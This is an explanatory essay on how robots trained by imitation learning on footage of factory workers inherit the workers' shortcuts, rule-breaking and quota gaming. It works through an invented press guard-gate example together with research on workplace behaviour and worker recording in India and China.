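# Whose intentions does a robot learn when it imitates imperfect human workers?

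## How robots learn from workers, and whose intentions are involved

In imitation learning, engineers record people doing a task and train a robot on the recordings, whereas older factory robots repeat movements that a programmer specified in advance. Increasingly, the people recorded are workers doing their ordinary jobs on sewing lines and at packing tables. These workers want to finish the task, but also to earn a wage and satisfy a supervisor, and their movements reflect all three aims. So it is not obvious whose intentions a robot learns when it imitates them.

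In an invented case, a worker feeds metal blanks into a press. A guard gate stands between the worker and the part of the press that comes down, and the factory's written rule is to close the gate before every stroke. The press also runs with the gate open, which shortens a cycle from 12 seconds to 9. The factory pays a bonus for output. A camera on the worker's head records 100 cycles, and in 80 of them the gate stays open.

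Closing the gate takes three seconds, so a worker who always closed it would make 300 parts an hour, and one who never closed it would make 400. The worker in the recording, who sometimes closes it, completes the 100 cycles in 16 minutes, an average of 375 parts an hour and a quarter more than the rule allows. A company then buys the footage to train a robot that loads presses. The video shows hands, blanks, a gate and a press, but not how the worker is paid or what the rules are.

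### Five sets of intentions at one press

At least five sets of intentions either shaped those cycles or have some claim on what the robot should do.

The obvious candidate is the worker, who wants to make parts, avoid losing fingers and not be exhausted by mid-afternoon. Working a gate three hundred times an hour is tedious, which alone may explain some of the cycles with the gate open. The 20 cycles with it closed are harder to interpret. The worker may close the gate when a blank sits badly and the danger feels real, in which case the footage captures some skilled judgement about risk. The worker may also have closed it because a supervisor was walking past.

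Some of what looks like the worker's aim comes from the pay scheme. Under an output bonus, the worker acts as if saving three seconds were worth more than the gate's protection. Without the bonus, the worker might well close the gate. This matters more for a robot than for a new human colleague, because a robot that hurries past the gate is copying what the worker did for a bonus, and the robot earns nothing.

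The employer has stated aims and tolerated ones. Its rules say the gate must be closed, but it also designed the bonus, and any manager who reads the production figures can work out that nobody makes 375 parts an hour with a 12-second cycle. It is unclear whether silence about that number amounts to wanting it. A manager could fairly answer that nobody did the division, and that neglect is different from a wish. More footage of the press would not settle this, because the evidence is in the manager's office.

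Whether the safety rule still applies to a robot depends on what the rule was for. If the gate exists only to keep hands out of the press, the robot could arguably leave it open, since a crushed gripper can be repaired. But if the gate also stops fragments from flying out or a passer-by from reaching in, the robot still has reason to close it.

The last interests involved are those of people nearby, such as the colleague at the next bench or the technician who clears jams. They get no share of the bonus and may never appear on camera. A worker who leaves the gate open mostly risks their own hand, and knows where it is, but when a robot leaves the gate open, all of the remaining risk of injury falls on other people.

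For most of each cycle these intentions agree. Everybody wants the blank to go in straight and the part to come out sound, which is why footage of imperfect workers is worth buying. The intentions differ at the gate. The deployer, the organisation that puts the trained robot to work and answers for what it does, may be none of the five parties. It can be a different company in a different country, with no knowledge of the bonus.

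### Copying an action and inferring an aim

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of behaviour that engineers use to train a robot, and the demonstrator is the person recorded. At the press, a demonstration might be one cycle or the whole run of 100. The engineers' goal is to produce a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For example, a policy might repeatedly take in a camera image and output an arm movement.

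Direct copying, which the technical literature calls behavioural cloning, is the simplest way to train a policy. For each moment of the demonstration, the network predicts the demonstrator's next action from what was in view, and engineers adjust it until its predictions come close. The training produces only a policy and never involves a guess about what the worker was trying to achieve. If the worker usually leaves the gate open in a given position, then "leave it open" is the right answer, because predictions are judged only by how closely they match the worker's actions.

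Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a reward function rather than a policy. A reward function is a numerical score for states and actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve. For the press, it might give points for each finished part, subtract a little for every second, and subtract a great deal for a hand under an open press. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly, whereas IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Engineers then need a further round of planning or training to turn the reward function IRL finds into a policy.

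Only inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to recover the workers' aim, because only IRL represents that aim explicitly, as a reward function. The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the factory installs a new gate that closes instantly. If the reward function correctly accounted for the danger to hands, a robot that used it to make a new plan would close the gate every time, since doing so would no longer cause a delay. A cloned policy would most likely keep leaving the gate open, because the workers did so in the recordings.

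Inverse reinforcement learning may not recover the worker's actual aims, though. A worker who thinks gates are pointless would also leave the gate open eighty times, so the method could return a score that gives the gate no value at all. Choosing between the two readings requires a behaviour model, an assumption about how a person's aims produce their actions, and much can go wrong with that assumption. Even a perfect result would cover only the worker's aims, under that bonus and on those days, and not the aims of the technician who clears the jams.

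Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, gives VLAs as a prominent example of models that learn a direct mapping from sensory inputs to actions. The instruction supplies only part of the missing aim. "Load the press" identifies the job but doesn't specify what to do about the gate, and if the model learned the job from demonstrations, it also learned how to do the job from them.

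### How companies record people at work

Companies gather this material in three main ways, and each captures a different part of what happens at a workplace.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while the system records the commands and what the robot's cameras see. This suits direct copying well, because every image is paired with the action that followed it. However, it requires a robot and usually a special site. The person at the controls is also seldom the shop-floor worker who earns a bonus, so the data reflects any targets the data company sets for its operators and loses some of the pressures of the shop floor.

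Some workers demonstrate tasks using hand-held grippers shaped like a robot's claw, which leaves engineers less work in converting human movements into robot movements. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes the offices of Objectways, a data company in the south Indian city of Karur, where young men with cameras on their heads use these grippers to screw bottle lids on and off, repeating the movement about 100 times.

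Egocentric video, first-person footage from a camera worn on the head or face, is the cheapest to start and has grown fastest. It needs no robot. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) describes a garment factory that gave its sewing workers head-mounted cameras and paid them 10 yuan extra for each hour they wore one. Their work did not change. Data companies then clean and label the video and sell it to robot developers.

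Recording work without changing it is a selling point. 高 (2026), in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, quotes a partner in Cervo, a firm that records in shops, factories and homes in China, India and South America. The partner thinks that robots trained on real working habits fit real workplaces better. That is plausible, because staged demonstrations leave out difficulties such as an awkward bin or a sticky drawer. But real working habits also include bad ones, such as leaving a gate open, and buyers of the recordings get those too.

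Companies are collecting large amounts of video of people's work and plan to collect much more. Build AI, a startup that moved from San Francisco to Bangalore, had put cameras on 14,000 workers and collected over a million hours by August, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *时薪多1块8，工人亲手教AI抢自己饭碗* (2026). Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that Memories.ai, a San Francisco company that pays gig workers to film themselves, passed a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial and wants ten million by March 2027. JD, the Chinese online retailer, plans to gather ten million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, and contributors to Index, an app from the American humanoid maker Figure, have uploaded 37.5 million clips, by 易's account. 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, writes that a single American customer of the video-analysis company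 TwelveLabs asks for at least 7.3 million hours of analysis a year. That is 20,000 hours of video a day, too much for any team of people to watch in full for details such as an open gate.

Prices vary with how much work has gone into the footage. An Indian housewife who filmed herself slicing mangoes earned just over two dollars for an hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Raw Indian footage sells for more than $7 an hour and finely labelled footage for $15 to $30, according to 凤凰AI研究院. In China, 易 puts the selling price at 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the sewing workers' 10 yuan is between a thirtieth and a tenth of it. Preparing footage may cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate of about 100 yuan to capture an hour and 500 to 700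 to make it fit for training. Those costs are well above 易's selling price, so the two sets of figures probably describe different grades of product.

凤凰AI研究院 gives "right hand holds knife, blade towards the tomato" as an example of a fine-grained label. A similar label for the press would record the hand and the blank, but it would include the gate only if the buyer had thought to ask for it.

Nobody has a firm figure for the size of the world market for robot-training data. 高 cites an industry report that puts it at $242 million in 2025 and forecasts $5.25 billion for 2030. 易 cites the brokerage Zheshang Securities, which expects 174 billion yuan by 2030, several times as much. The growth is not in dispute, but either forecast could be very wrong.

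Some of these arrangements add another incentive to the factory's own. 易 reports that Mifeng, a Chinese data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, pays its contributors 20 yuan for each valid hour, or up to 45 with daily incentives, and discards footage that fails its checks. Contributors may also pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone recording on those terms has an incentive to accumulate valid hours, whatever the task.

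Many other demonstrators do not know that their recorded work is meant to teach robots. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times before NPR's reporter told her what the footage was for. Garment workers near Delhi wore cameras from the startup Egolab without being told why, according to The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*. A worker at another factory in the area told Scroll, for *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, that executives said they wanted to find out what people did on their shifts and for how long. The factories took payment for the recordings, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarizes a Guardian investigation.

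Besides the obvious worry about consent, recording workers creates a problem for the robot's learning, because the workers may not be trying to teach. Kirubakaran was packing aprons, not demonstrating the proper way to do it for a learner. A worker who believes the camera is there to time the shift has a reason to look busy, but not necessarily a reason to show a robot how the job should be done.

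Footage can lose all its context once it leaves the factory. Build AI has released an open collection called Egocentric-10K. Voxel51's *Egocentric 10K Subset* offers the part from one site, "Factory 51", under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The collection is video only, without speech or text. If workers at Factory 51 had a bonus, a developer who downloads the clips has no way to know about it.

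### How far the robots have got

Video of people alone is not yet enough to produce a working factory robot. Developers still have to translate human movements into actions that suit the robot's body, and an Nvidia director told Shao that recognising an activity is different from knowing exactly how a hand grips a tool. Video also captures little about force and touch. An hour of video from the press would show where the worker's fingers go but not how hard they push the blank into place. EconoTimes points out that EgoScale, a research project that reported gains from training on human video, also used matched demonstrations by humans and robots, then further training on the robot.

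But the video seems to help. Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of first-person human footage for its robot model GR00T 2, and 易 reports that average progress across 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

The best-known factory result of late 2026 comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On 10 November it released a new VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as its most capable yet. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids, from the American firm Apptronik, had a 96% success rate in an accompanying trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into the right containers. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

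Mercedes and its partners call this a proof of concept, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. A 96% success rate would mean much less over fifty attempts than over fifty thousand. Still, Apptronik's chief executive told reporters that a few weeks of post-training (extra training for a particular job) had markedly improved performance, and that it dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. Results on other tasks were more uneven. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) lists success rates rising from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for unhooking a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

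Robots of this kind can now do some simple line work, and loading a press is fairly similar to sorting brackets. They are also getting easier to adapt. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that the on-robot version of its model can adjust to a new robot body with a few hours of data. If a few hours are also enough to teach a robot one station on a line, one worker's shift could supply most of what it learns there, including what to do about the gate. A success rate like the one from the Mercedes trial would not reveal the problem, because it counts only correctly placed parts, and the worker at the press places them correctly in all 100 cycles.

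## Shortcuts, rule-breaking and quota gaming in workers' recordings

Like the worker who leaves the press's gate open, people commonly skip steps, ignore rules and adjust their pace to targets, usually for reasons that make sense to them. Footage shows the skipped step but not the reason, and whether a robot should skip the step too depends largely on that reason.

The psychologist James Reason separated errors, in which people fail to do what they meant to or have the wrong plan, from violations, in which they knowingly break a rule. That distinction is hard to apply to video, because a clip of the worker at the press forgetting the gate looks the same as a clip of the worker skipping it to save three seconds.

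Calling such work imperfect also assumes a standard, usually management's. Tom Lupton, who worked on the shop floor at two sites in 1955 and 1956, worried that earlier researchers had treated management's goals as beyond question, according to Talking About Organizations. The written procedure is the easiest standard to apply, but workers sometimes have better methods than the people who wrote it.

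### Slips

In a slip, the worker intends to follow the procedure but fails, perhaps by reaching for the gate and missing the handle. A viewer who assumes that people do what they intend will mistake the slip for a choice.

Badly designed equipment causes some of these failures. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied nurses in American hospitals who had to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, so that a computer could compare both with the prescription. The scanners beeped for most functions, so a nurse could mistake a warning for a confirmation. That nurse would carry on in the belief that the medicine had passed the check, but on video would appear to ignore the warning.

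### Shortcuts

Taking a shortcut means skipping or shortening a prescribed step to save time or effort. The worker still wants the same result and often achieves it.

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, describes many shortcuts at a 14,000-person phone factory in southern China. He placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. During their breaks, the students dictated what they had seen. They observed for about 800 hours in all. At one station, the posted procedure required operators to handle every circuit board twice, once to fit a labelled cover and once to scan the label. The operators instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll, stuck them onto a tray of covers and then fitted the covers, so they handled each board only once. One student estimated that applying the labels this way was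 at least four times faster.

This shortcut is probably a better method, and a company would want its robot to learn it. Leaving the press's gate open can look much the same on video, because both skip a movement. To tell them apart, a viewer has to know what the missing movement was for.

A shortcut can work throughout the recordings and still be unsafe. When a dose consisted of several tablets, some of the nurses whom Koppel and colleagues studied scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet once. This does no harm if the packets match, but it misses a packet that holds a different strength or a similar-looking drug. A hundred hours of footage might not include such a packet, so a viewer could easily conclude that scanning the other packets achieves nothing.

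### Rules that nobody follows

A routine violation is rule-breaking that has become a group's normal way of working. A worker who breaks the rule may intend only to do the job as colleagues taught it.

At the phone factory, the rules required everyone on the line to wear gloves or rubber fingertip covers. Many operators wore only one glove or cut the fingertips off their gloves, because small parts are easier to handle with bare fingers. One told Bernstein's team that some tasks didn't need gloves and that management insisted on them for show. New recruits learned these habits too. Everybody laughed when a visitor to the line asked the operators not to teach a newcomer their bad habits.

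Large amounts of footage make this problem worse. If forty operators who learned from one another all work with bare fingertips, a viewer will probably conclude that this is the correct way to do it, even though the recordings are closer to repeated examples of one habit than to independent judgements about gloves.

A supervisor who walks through the shot without objecting is weak evidence too. One line leader said the best line leaders worked by "keeping one eye closed and one eye open". They pretended not to see deviations when their own superiors were present, but watched them openly when alone with the team. A supervisor on film may therefore stay silent only because they also have a target to meet.

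### Rules that get in the way

Sometimes a worker breaks a rule because following it would stop the job. Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround in the hospital barcode system and 31 probable causes. These included wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, medicine barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, dead scanner batteries, and some computer carts that were too big for the patients' rooms.

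The nurses wanted to get medicines to patients, without waking them if possible. Some stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, supply cupboards or their own belts and scanned those instead. A viewer might conclude that these nurses didn't care which patient was in the bed. A viewer who knew nothing about hospitals might draw a worse conclusion, that scanning a barcode on the doorjamb is how nurses check a patient's identity.

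The researchers combined observations and interviews from 2003 to 2006 with a month of computer logs from four hospitals. The logs covered 307,698 medicine administrations. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. Of the about 6,000 patient overrides whose reasons the researchers could classify, 3,631 involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and only 12 were attributed to scanning being slower or harder than another method.

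Those figures probably understate how many workarounds there were and how much haste contributed to them. A nurse who scans the copy on the doorjamb doesn't have to override anything, so the log shows a normal scan. The nurses also gave the reasons themselves, and "the barcode wouldn't scan" is presumably easier to tell an employer than "I was in a hurry".

The phone factory had a similar conflict over staffing. The rules allowed one operator per station, but on part of one line a student counted 17 people at 13 stations. Operators said they needed the extra workers to meet the target. When important visitors came, staff led the extra workers to a rest area. Anyone filming the line during a visit would have concluded that the smaller crew could do the work.

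### Working to the number

Quota gaming means acting to meet a measured target in ways that do not serve the target's purpose. Hurrying past the gate for a bonus is an obvious example, but working slowly can also be quota gaming.

The sociologist Donald Roy spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in a machine shop, without telling managers or colleagues that he was studying them. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), the French translation of his 1952 article, reports his earnings. The shop paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Operators worked to earn about $1.25 an hour on jobs that could pay that much, and on other jobs they took their time and collected the guaranteed minimum.

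About half of Roy's 1,350.9 piecework hours fell below the 85-cent line. In 74% of the hours above it, he earned between $1.25 and $1.34, and he earned more than that for only an hour and a half. If the jobs had produced this pattern, almost all of them would have had to be either bad or worth exactly $1.25. It is much more likely that the operators stopped at $1.25.

His colleagues told him why. Jack Starkey, an experienced driller, said that if he reported enough work to earn $1.50 an hour, the department that set the rates would arrive the next day, retime the job and halve the price. Roy tried working as fast as he could on 20 jobs and calculated that he could have averaged $2.01 an hour on them. At that pace, he would have needed 286 fewer hours than the 786.5 he spent on those jobs, a reduction of 36%. The estimate depends on fairly short trials. The idle time he recorded from March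 to August was lower, at 17% of the hours he spent on jobs that reached the ceiling.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back output because they expect a good result to raise management's later demands. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) calls the anecdotal evidence ample but says output restriction is hard to identify empirically. Roy was also careful about the cause. Talk of price cuts accompanied the ceiling in his shop, but proving that fear of cuts produced it would have required removing the fear and observing the result.

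A recording of this shop would have been seriously misleading about how long the work took. Ed Sokolsky, who shared Starkey's machine and worked nights, told Roy that on one job he finished ten hours' worth of work in four hours and then killed time. On the day shift, with managers around, Starkey had to stretch the same job over eight hours. A viewer who saw only Starkey would conclude that the parts needed slow drilling.

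Even an expert watching in person might have struggled to tell that a worker was being slow on purpose. During a long dispute over the price of one part, an operator named Al McCann made about three an hour and said the fastest possible time was exactly 16 minutes each. A foreman sat behind him for at least an hour while he worked without a break but deliberately slowly. Two days later McCann reported that the price had gone up. Some weeks after that, he gave up hope of another rise, sped up the machine and was soon making more than five an hour, by Roy's calculation.

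Judging by Roy's shop, the press worker may instead be closing the gate in those 20 cycles to slow down. At 400 parts an hour, a manager might notice and raise the target, whereas closing the gate in one cycle out of five keeps output at 375. If that is the reason, the 20 cycles aren't evidence of how dangerous the worker thought the press was.

### Why paying for output reduces care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how a bonus for one part of a job can harm the rest of it. Their model covers any number of tasks, but two are enough for the press.

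Suppose the worker gives an amount of attention *t*₁ to making parts and *t*₂ to working the gate. Both matter to the employer, whose benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). Attention is tiring, and its cost to the worker, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends on the total. The employer can count parts easily but not gate closings, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* per part. If *x*(*t*₁) is the expected number of parts, the worker chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to make this as large as possible:

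*α* · *x*(*t*₁) − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The fixed wage drops out because it is the same whatever the worker does. Attention to the gate appears only as effort the worker would rather avoid, and the employer's benefit *B* doesn't appear at all. In this simple version, the worker never closes the gate. A real worker also wants to avoid losing their fingers, which is a reason to close it, but the bonus is still a reason not to. Closing the gate takes three seconds, a third of a nine-second cycle, so each closing costs the worker a third of the bonus on one part. Without the bonus, closing it would take effort but wouldn't reduce the worker's pay.

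Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for workers' attention. A fixed wage is sometimes the best contract, even when output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Instead of adjusting pay, an employer can restrict what workers do, for example by installing a press that will not run with its gate open.

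If the factory does neither, a viewer of the footage will tend to blame the worker's attitude to safety for something that the bonus partly caused. Bonuses don't explain all rule-breaking, though. Operators at the phone factory earned a flat rate per shift, and Bernstein found nothing in their pay or discipline that explained why they departed from the procedures, although they did have output targets and managers complained when a line fell behind. A deployer who learns that a factory paid fixed wages therefore can't assume that its workers followed the rules. The two-task model also leaves out the main worry in Roy's shop, that good output today would mean a lower price tomorrow, because the worker in the model chooses only once.

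### What people do when someone is watching

People often behave differently when they are being observed, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The discussion so far has mostly assumed that workers act as if nobody were filming them.

The original evidence is doubtful for the Hawthorne effect, the textbook expectation that people do better simply because someone is studying them. That evidence came from experiments that began in the 1920s at the American factory the effect is named after. When Franke (1978) reanalysed the data, discipline, economic hardship and the quality of the raw materials accounted for most of the changes in output.

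Bernstein found the reverse at a phone factory. Operators taught the undercover students early on how to behave when a manager or customer came into view. They put their gloves on properly and switched to the posted procedures, many of which were slower than their own methods. Output fell when anyone came to look. The operators intended to avoid trouble and having to explain themselves, but an observer would have concluded that they normally made phones by the posted procedures.

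He then had curtains hung around two randomly chosen lines for five months to block observers' view, because an operator had remarked that the line would be far more productive behind a curtain. Each line ran a day and a night shift, so he could compare four curtained groups with 28 others. Behind the curtains, output rose from 216 defect-free units an hour to 240. On the other lines it barely changed, from about 219 to 218. Depending on the statistical model, the curtains added between 14.5 and 25 units an hour.

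The night shift's output also rose, even though its workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, so the workers were probably not just responding to special attention. Two lines is a small sample, though, and the experiment measured defects and speed, not injuries, so the only evidence that the operators' methods caused no safety problems is their own assurance.

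When workers act for the camera, their recordings contain fewer bad habits but also less of the skill the robot developer is paying for. If the press worker expects a supervisor to watch the video, the worker will probably close the gate more often, and the footage will be safer to learn from than the worker's normal behaviour. But the worker will also hide methods like the quick way of labelling covers, since management might object to those too.

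A head-mounted camera is also harder to perform for than a visiting manager. Operators in the phone factory could recognise managers from far away by the colour of their hats, and had to keep up the act for only a few minutes. A camera runs all shift, and its wearer cannot know which minutes anybody will watch, so taking it off is easier than keeping up the act.

### The cameras at two Indian garment factories

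Workers at two garment factories near Delhi did this in the spring of 2026. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), an openDemocracy investigation that The Wire also carried, draws on interviews with 20 workers from Pearl Apparel and Pearl Global Industries, which are unconnected despite their names. The cameras came from the data startup Egolab, which Build AI had recently bought.

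Hardly anyone on the shop floor seems to have known what the footage was for. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and order more, which would lead to pay rises. A human resources manager there said senior management had given no explanation, so staff told workers the videos would train future employees. The camera teams talked about calculating output and time. At Pearl Global, a supervisor told Sonu Kumar, a young tailor, that the footage was for "training" but didn't say who would be trained. Some workers guessed its real purpose. Ankush Yadav and his friends at Pearl Apparel took out the memory cards and watched the footage on their phones.

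Egolab promised factories free efficiency reports based on the same footage in return for access, which gave managers their own reason to want the cameras on. Scroll saw a sample report that identified a "best worker" and a "worst worker" by time spent working. It estimated that employees were idle for an average of 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees a day. It classed 51% of idle time as socialising, citing people from different stations who had gathered near one camera wearer between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. The sample was sales material, so its figures may not describe either Pearl factory.

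Those people may have just been chatting. They may also have been asking how to do the job, if the person wearing the camera was somebody like the master tailor openDemocracy interviewed, who sews the prototype that the other tailors copy.

According to The India Forum, workers at both factories quietly resisted: they stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to spoil the footage. Veena Devi, at Pearl Apparel, said that her camera hurt her head and that she put it back on only because her supervisor kept asking. A manager there said that most people who took the camera off to go to the toilet did not put it back on, and that nobody wore it for the full eight hours. A worker at Pearl Global told Scroll that wearers could not talk to a spouse, wander about or chew tobacco, and that they sometimes switched the camera off.

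Egolab's documents describe workers as volunteers, but workers at Pearl Global said that nobody had obtained their consent. An Egolab executive told Scroll that the company had obtained it "in our own way" but did not explain what that meant. Scroll's sources described 12-hour shifts, with cameras on from ten to four for a planned week, while openDemocracy's sources described eight-hour shifts and two weeks of recording. It is therefore unclear how much of the working day the cameras were supposed to cover or actually covered.

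None of the workers quoted in either article said that they sewed differently for the camera. It is reasonable to suspect that some did, because each explanation for the cameras gave them a different reason to. A worker who expected a client to watch had a reason to sew neatly, and one who expected a time study had a reason to look busy, or to slow down as Roy's colleagues did. Workers at Pearl Global stopped work twice over pay around this time, and recording continued for a day or two after they returned. Slow sewing in those clips could reflect a difficult fabric, a sore head or a grievance about wages.

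The effect of refusing to be recorded is easier to infer. If workers remove their cameras when they want to talk, rest or avoid blame, the footage will contain too little of what they do at those times. The work would look less interrupted to a buyer than it was, even if nobody had acted for the camera.

The same could be true of the press. The recording has 80 cycles with the gate open and 20 with it closed. Suppose the worker, nervous about the rule, had switched the camera off for half of the cycles with the gate open and for none of the others. The worker would then have left the gate open in 160 of 180 cycles, or 89% instead of 80%. The missing 80 cycles would appear in the footage only as gaps, as a lunch break would.

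## What a robot reproduces when it copies workers directly

Direct copying reproduces how often workers do something as well as how they do it. The press worker left the guard gate open in 80 of the 100 recorded cycles, so a robot that copies the recording well will leave its own gate open in about 80% of cycles, whatever the worker's reasons were. If the worker's true rate was 89% but the camera missed some cycles, the robot still learns the recorded rate of 80%.

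### Why a good copy leaves the gate open

Behavioural cloning treats a recording as a long list of pairs. Each pair consists of an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and the action *a* that the demonstrator took next. For any observation, the policy *π* gives a probability to each action the robot could take. Engineers adjust the policy to make this sum over all *n* pairs as large as possible:

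log *π*(*a*₁ | *o*₁) + log *π*(*a*₂ | *o*₂) + … + log *π*(*a*ₙ | *o*ₙ)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The policy's loss is therefore very small when it gave the recorded action a high probability, and large when it gave that action a low probability.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all the press cycles look alike at the moment when the worker either reaches for the gate or doesn't. The policy then has one number to learn, the probability *p* of leaving the gate open, and its score for that decision over the whole recording is

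80 log *p* + 20 log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression is 80/*p* − 20/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = 0.8. Other values do worse:

| Probability of leaving the gate open | Score over the 100 cycles |
|---|---|
| 1% | −368.6 |
| 50% | −69.3 |
| 80% | −50.0 |
| 99% | −92.9 |

A robot that always closed the gate, as the factory's rule requires, would score minus infinity, because it would assign zero probability to leaving the gate open, which the worker did 80 times. More footage of the same worker doesn't help, because it mainly brings the robot's rate of breaking the rule closer to the worker's. The typical sampling error in that rate is four percentage points with 100 cycles and less than half a point with 10,000.

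### What moves the rate away from 80%

In practice a robot will often miss 80%, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Developers usually pool footage from many workers. If one worker never closes the gate and another always does, a robot trained on the same number of cycles from each will leave it open half the time, which is neither worker's practice. But companies buy footage by the hour. If the worker who skips the gate completes 400 cycles in an hour and the careful one completes 300, an hour from each gives 700 cycles, 57% of them with the gate open. Because shortcuts save time, footage bought by the hour will tend to overrepresent them.

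Some policies output a single movement instead of a set of probabilities. Engineers train them to minimise the squared distance from the recorded movement, so the best output is the average of what the workers did. If half the workers reach for the gate handle and half for the button that starts the press, the average is a reach into the empty space between them. Many newer policies can represent several distinct movements, so they avoid this problem, but they can also reproduce the shortcut accurately.

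How the robot uses its probabilities after training can make a bigger change. If it picks actions at random in proportion to them, it leaves the gate open in 80% of cycles, but if it always takes the most probable action, it leaves the gate open in every cycle. Always leaving the gate open matches the worker's choice in 80 cycles out of 100, whereas picking at random matches it in only 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). An engineer who scores the robot by how often it matches the recording would therefore rate the more dangerous setting as the more faithful copy.

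Copying the most common action removes rare lapses. If a worker forgot the gate once in fifty cycles, the robot would never forget it. But this works only when the mistake is less common than the correct action, so it doesn't remove routine violations.

Errors also compound. A cloned policy is most accurate in situations like the ones in the recordings, and each mistake takes the robot further away from them. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the policy errs with probability *ε* per step in familiar situations, the number of extra bad steps in a task of *T* steps can grow with *εT*² instead of *εT*, because one early mistake can spoil every step that follows. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 90 steps in a nine-second cycle. At one error per thousand steps, it could take about eight bad steps per cycle in the worst case, compared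 with fewer than one bad step every ten cycles if each error stayed isolated.

At the press, a fumbled blank might leave the robot's arm somewhere the worker's hands never went. No recorded cycle covers that position, so whether the robot then closes the gate is mostly luck. The standard remedy is DAgger, proposed by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, which lets the robot run, collects the situations it gets into and asks an expert for the right action in each. That deals with the drift, but the result depends on who the expert is. The worker on the bonus would probably say to leave the gate open, while a safety officer would say to close it.

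A robot that can't observe a cue the worker relied on can be more dangerous than the worker, even if it closes the gate just as often. Suppose the blank sat badly in 20 of 100 cycles, and the worker noticed this by touch and closed the gate in exactly those 20. The cycles look the same on video, so the robot closes the gate in a random fifth of them. On average, it leaves the gate open for 16 of the 20 badly seated blanks, while the worker left it open for none. But if the worker closed the gate only to keep output down to 375 parts an hour, closing it at random loses nothing of value.

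If the camera records the cue that workers respond to, how often the robot copies their response depends on how often the cue appears. For example, if a robot had learned to close the gate only for crooked blanks and the factory bought a feeder that always seated them straight, the robot would leave the gate open in every cycle.

### Copying a shortcut without the check

More information does not always help, because the policy may rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from recordings of the driver sees the road and the light. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until something presses the brake,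 so the car doesn't slow down for a pedestrian. A network that never sees the dashboard has to use the road, and drives better.

In experiments with video games and simulated control tasks, researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to the networks' input. These networks could predict the demonstrations well and still perform worse than networks without that input when they controlled the game or task.

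Something similar could easily happen at the press. Suppose the worker looks at each blank after placing it, then reaches for the start button if it sits flat or the gate handle if it is crooked. This check is what makes the shortcut tolerable, if anything does. This time the camera sees the blank clearly. But once the hand has started to move, its position also predicts where it is going, and does so more simply than the angle of the blank. A network that just continues the current movement will be right at nearly every one of the 90 steps in a cycle. It will be unreliable only at the step where the worker chooses between the button and the handle. Its predictions could be about 99% accurate without the blank having any influence on them.

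When this robot runs the press, it has no worker's hand to follow. Its arm starts towards the button because that is the more common movement, and continues because it has already started, so the robot copies the shortcut and skips the check.

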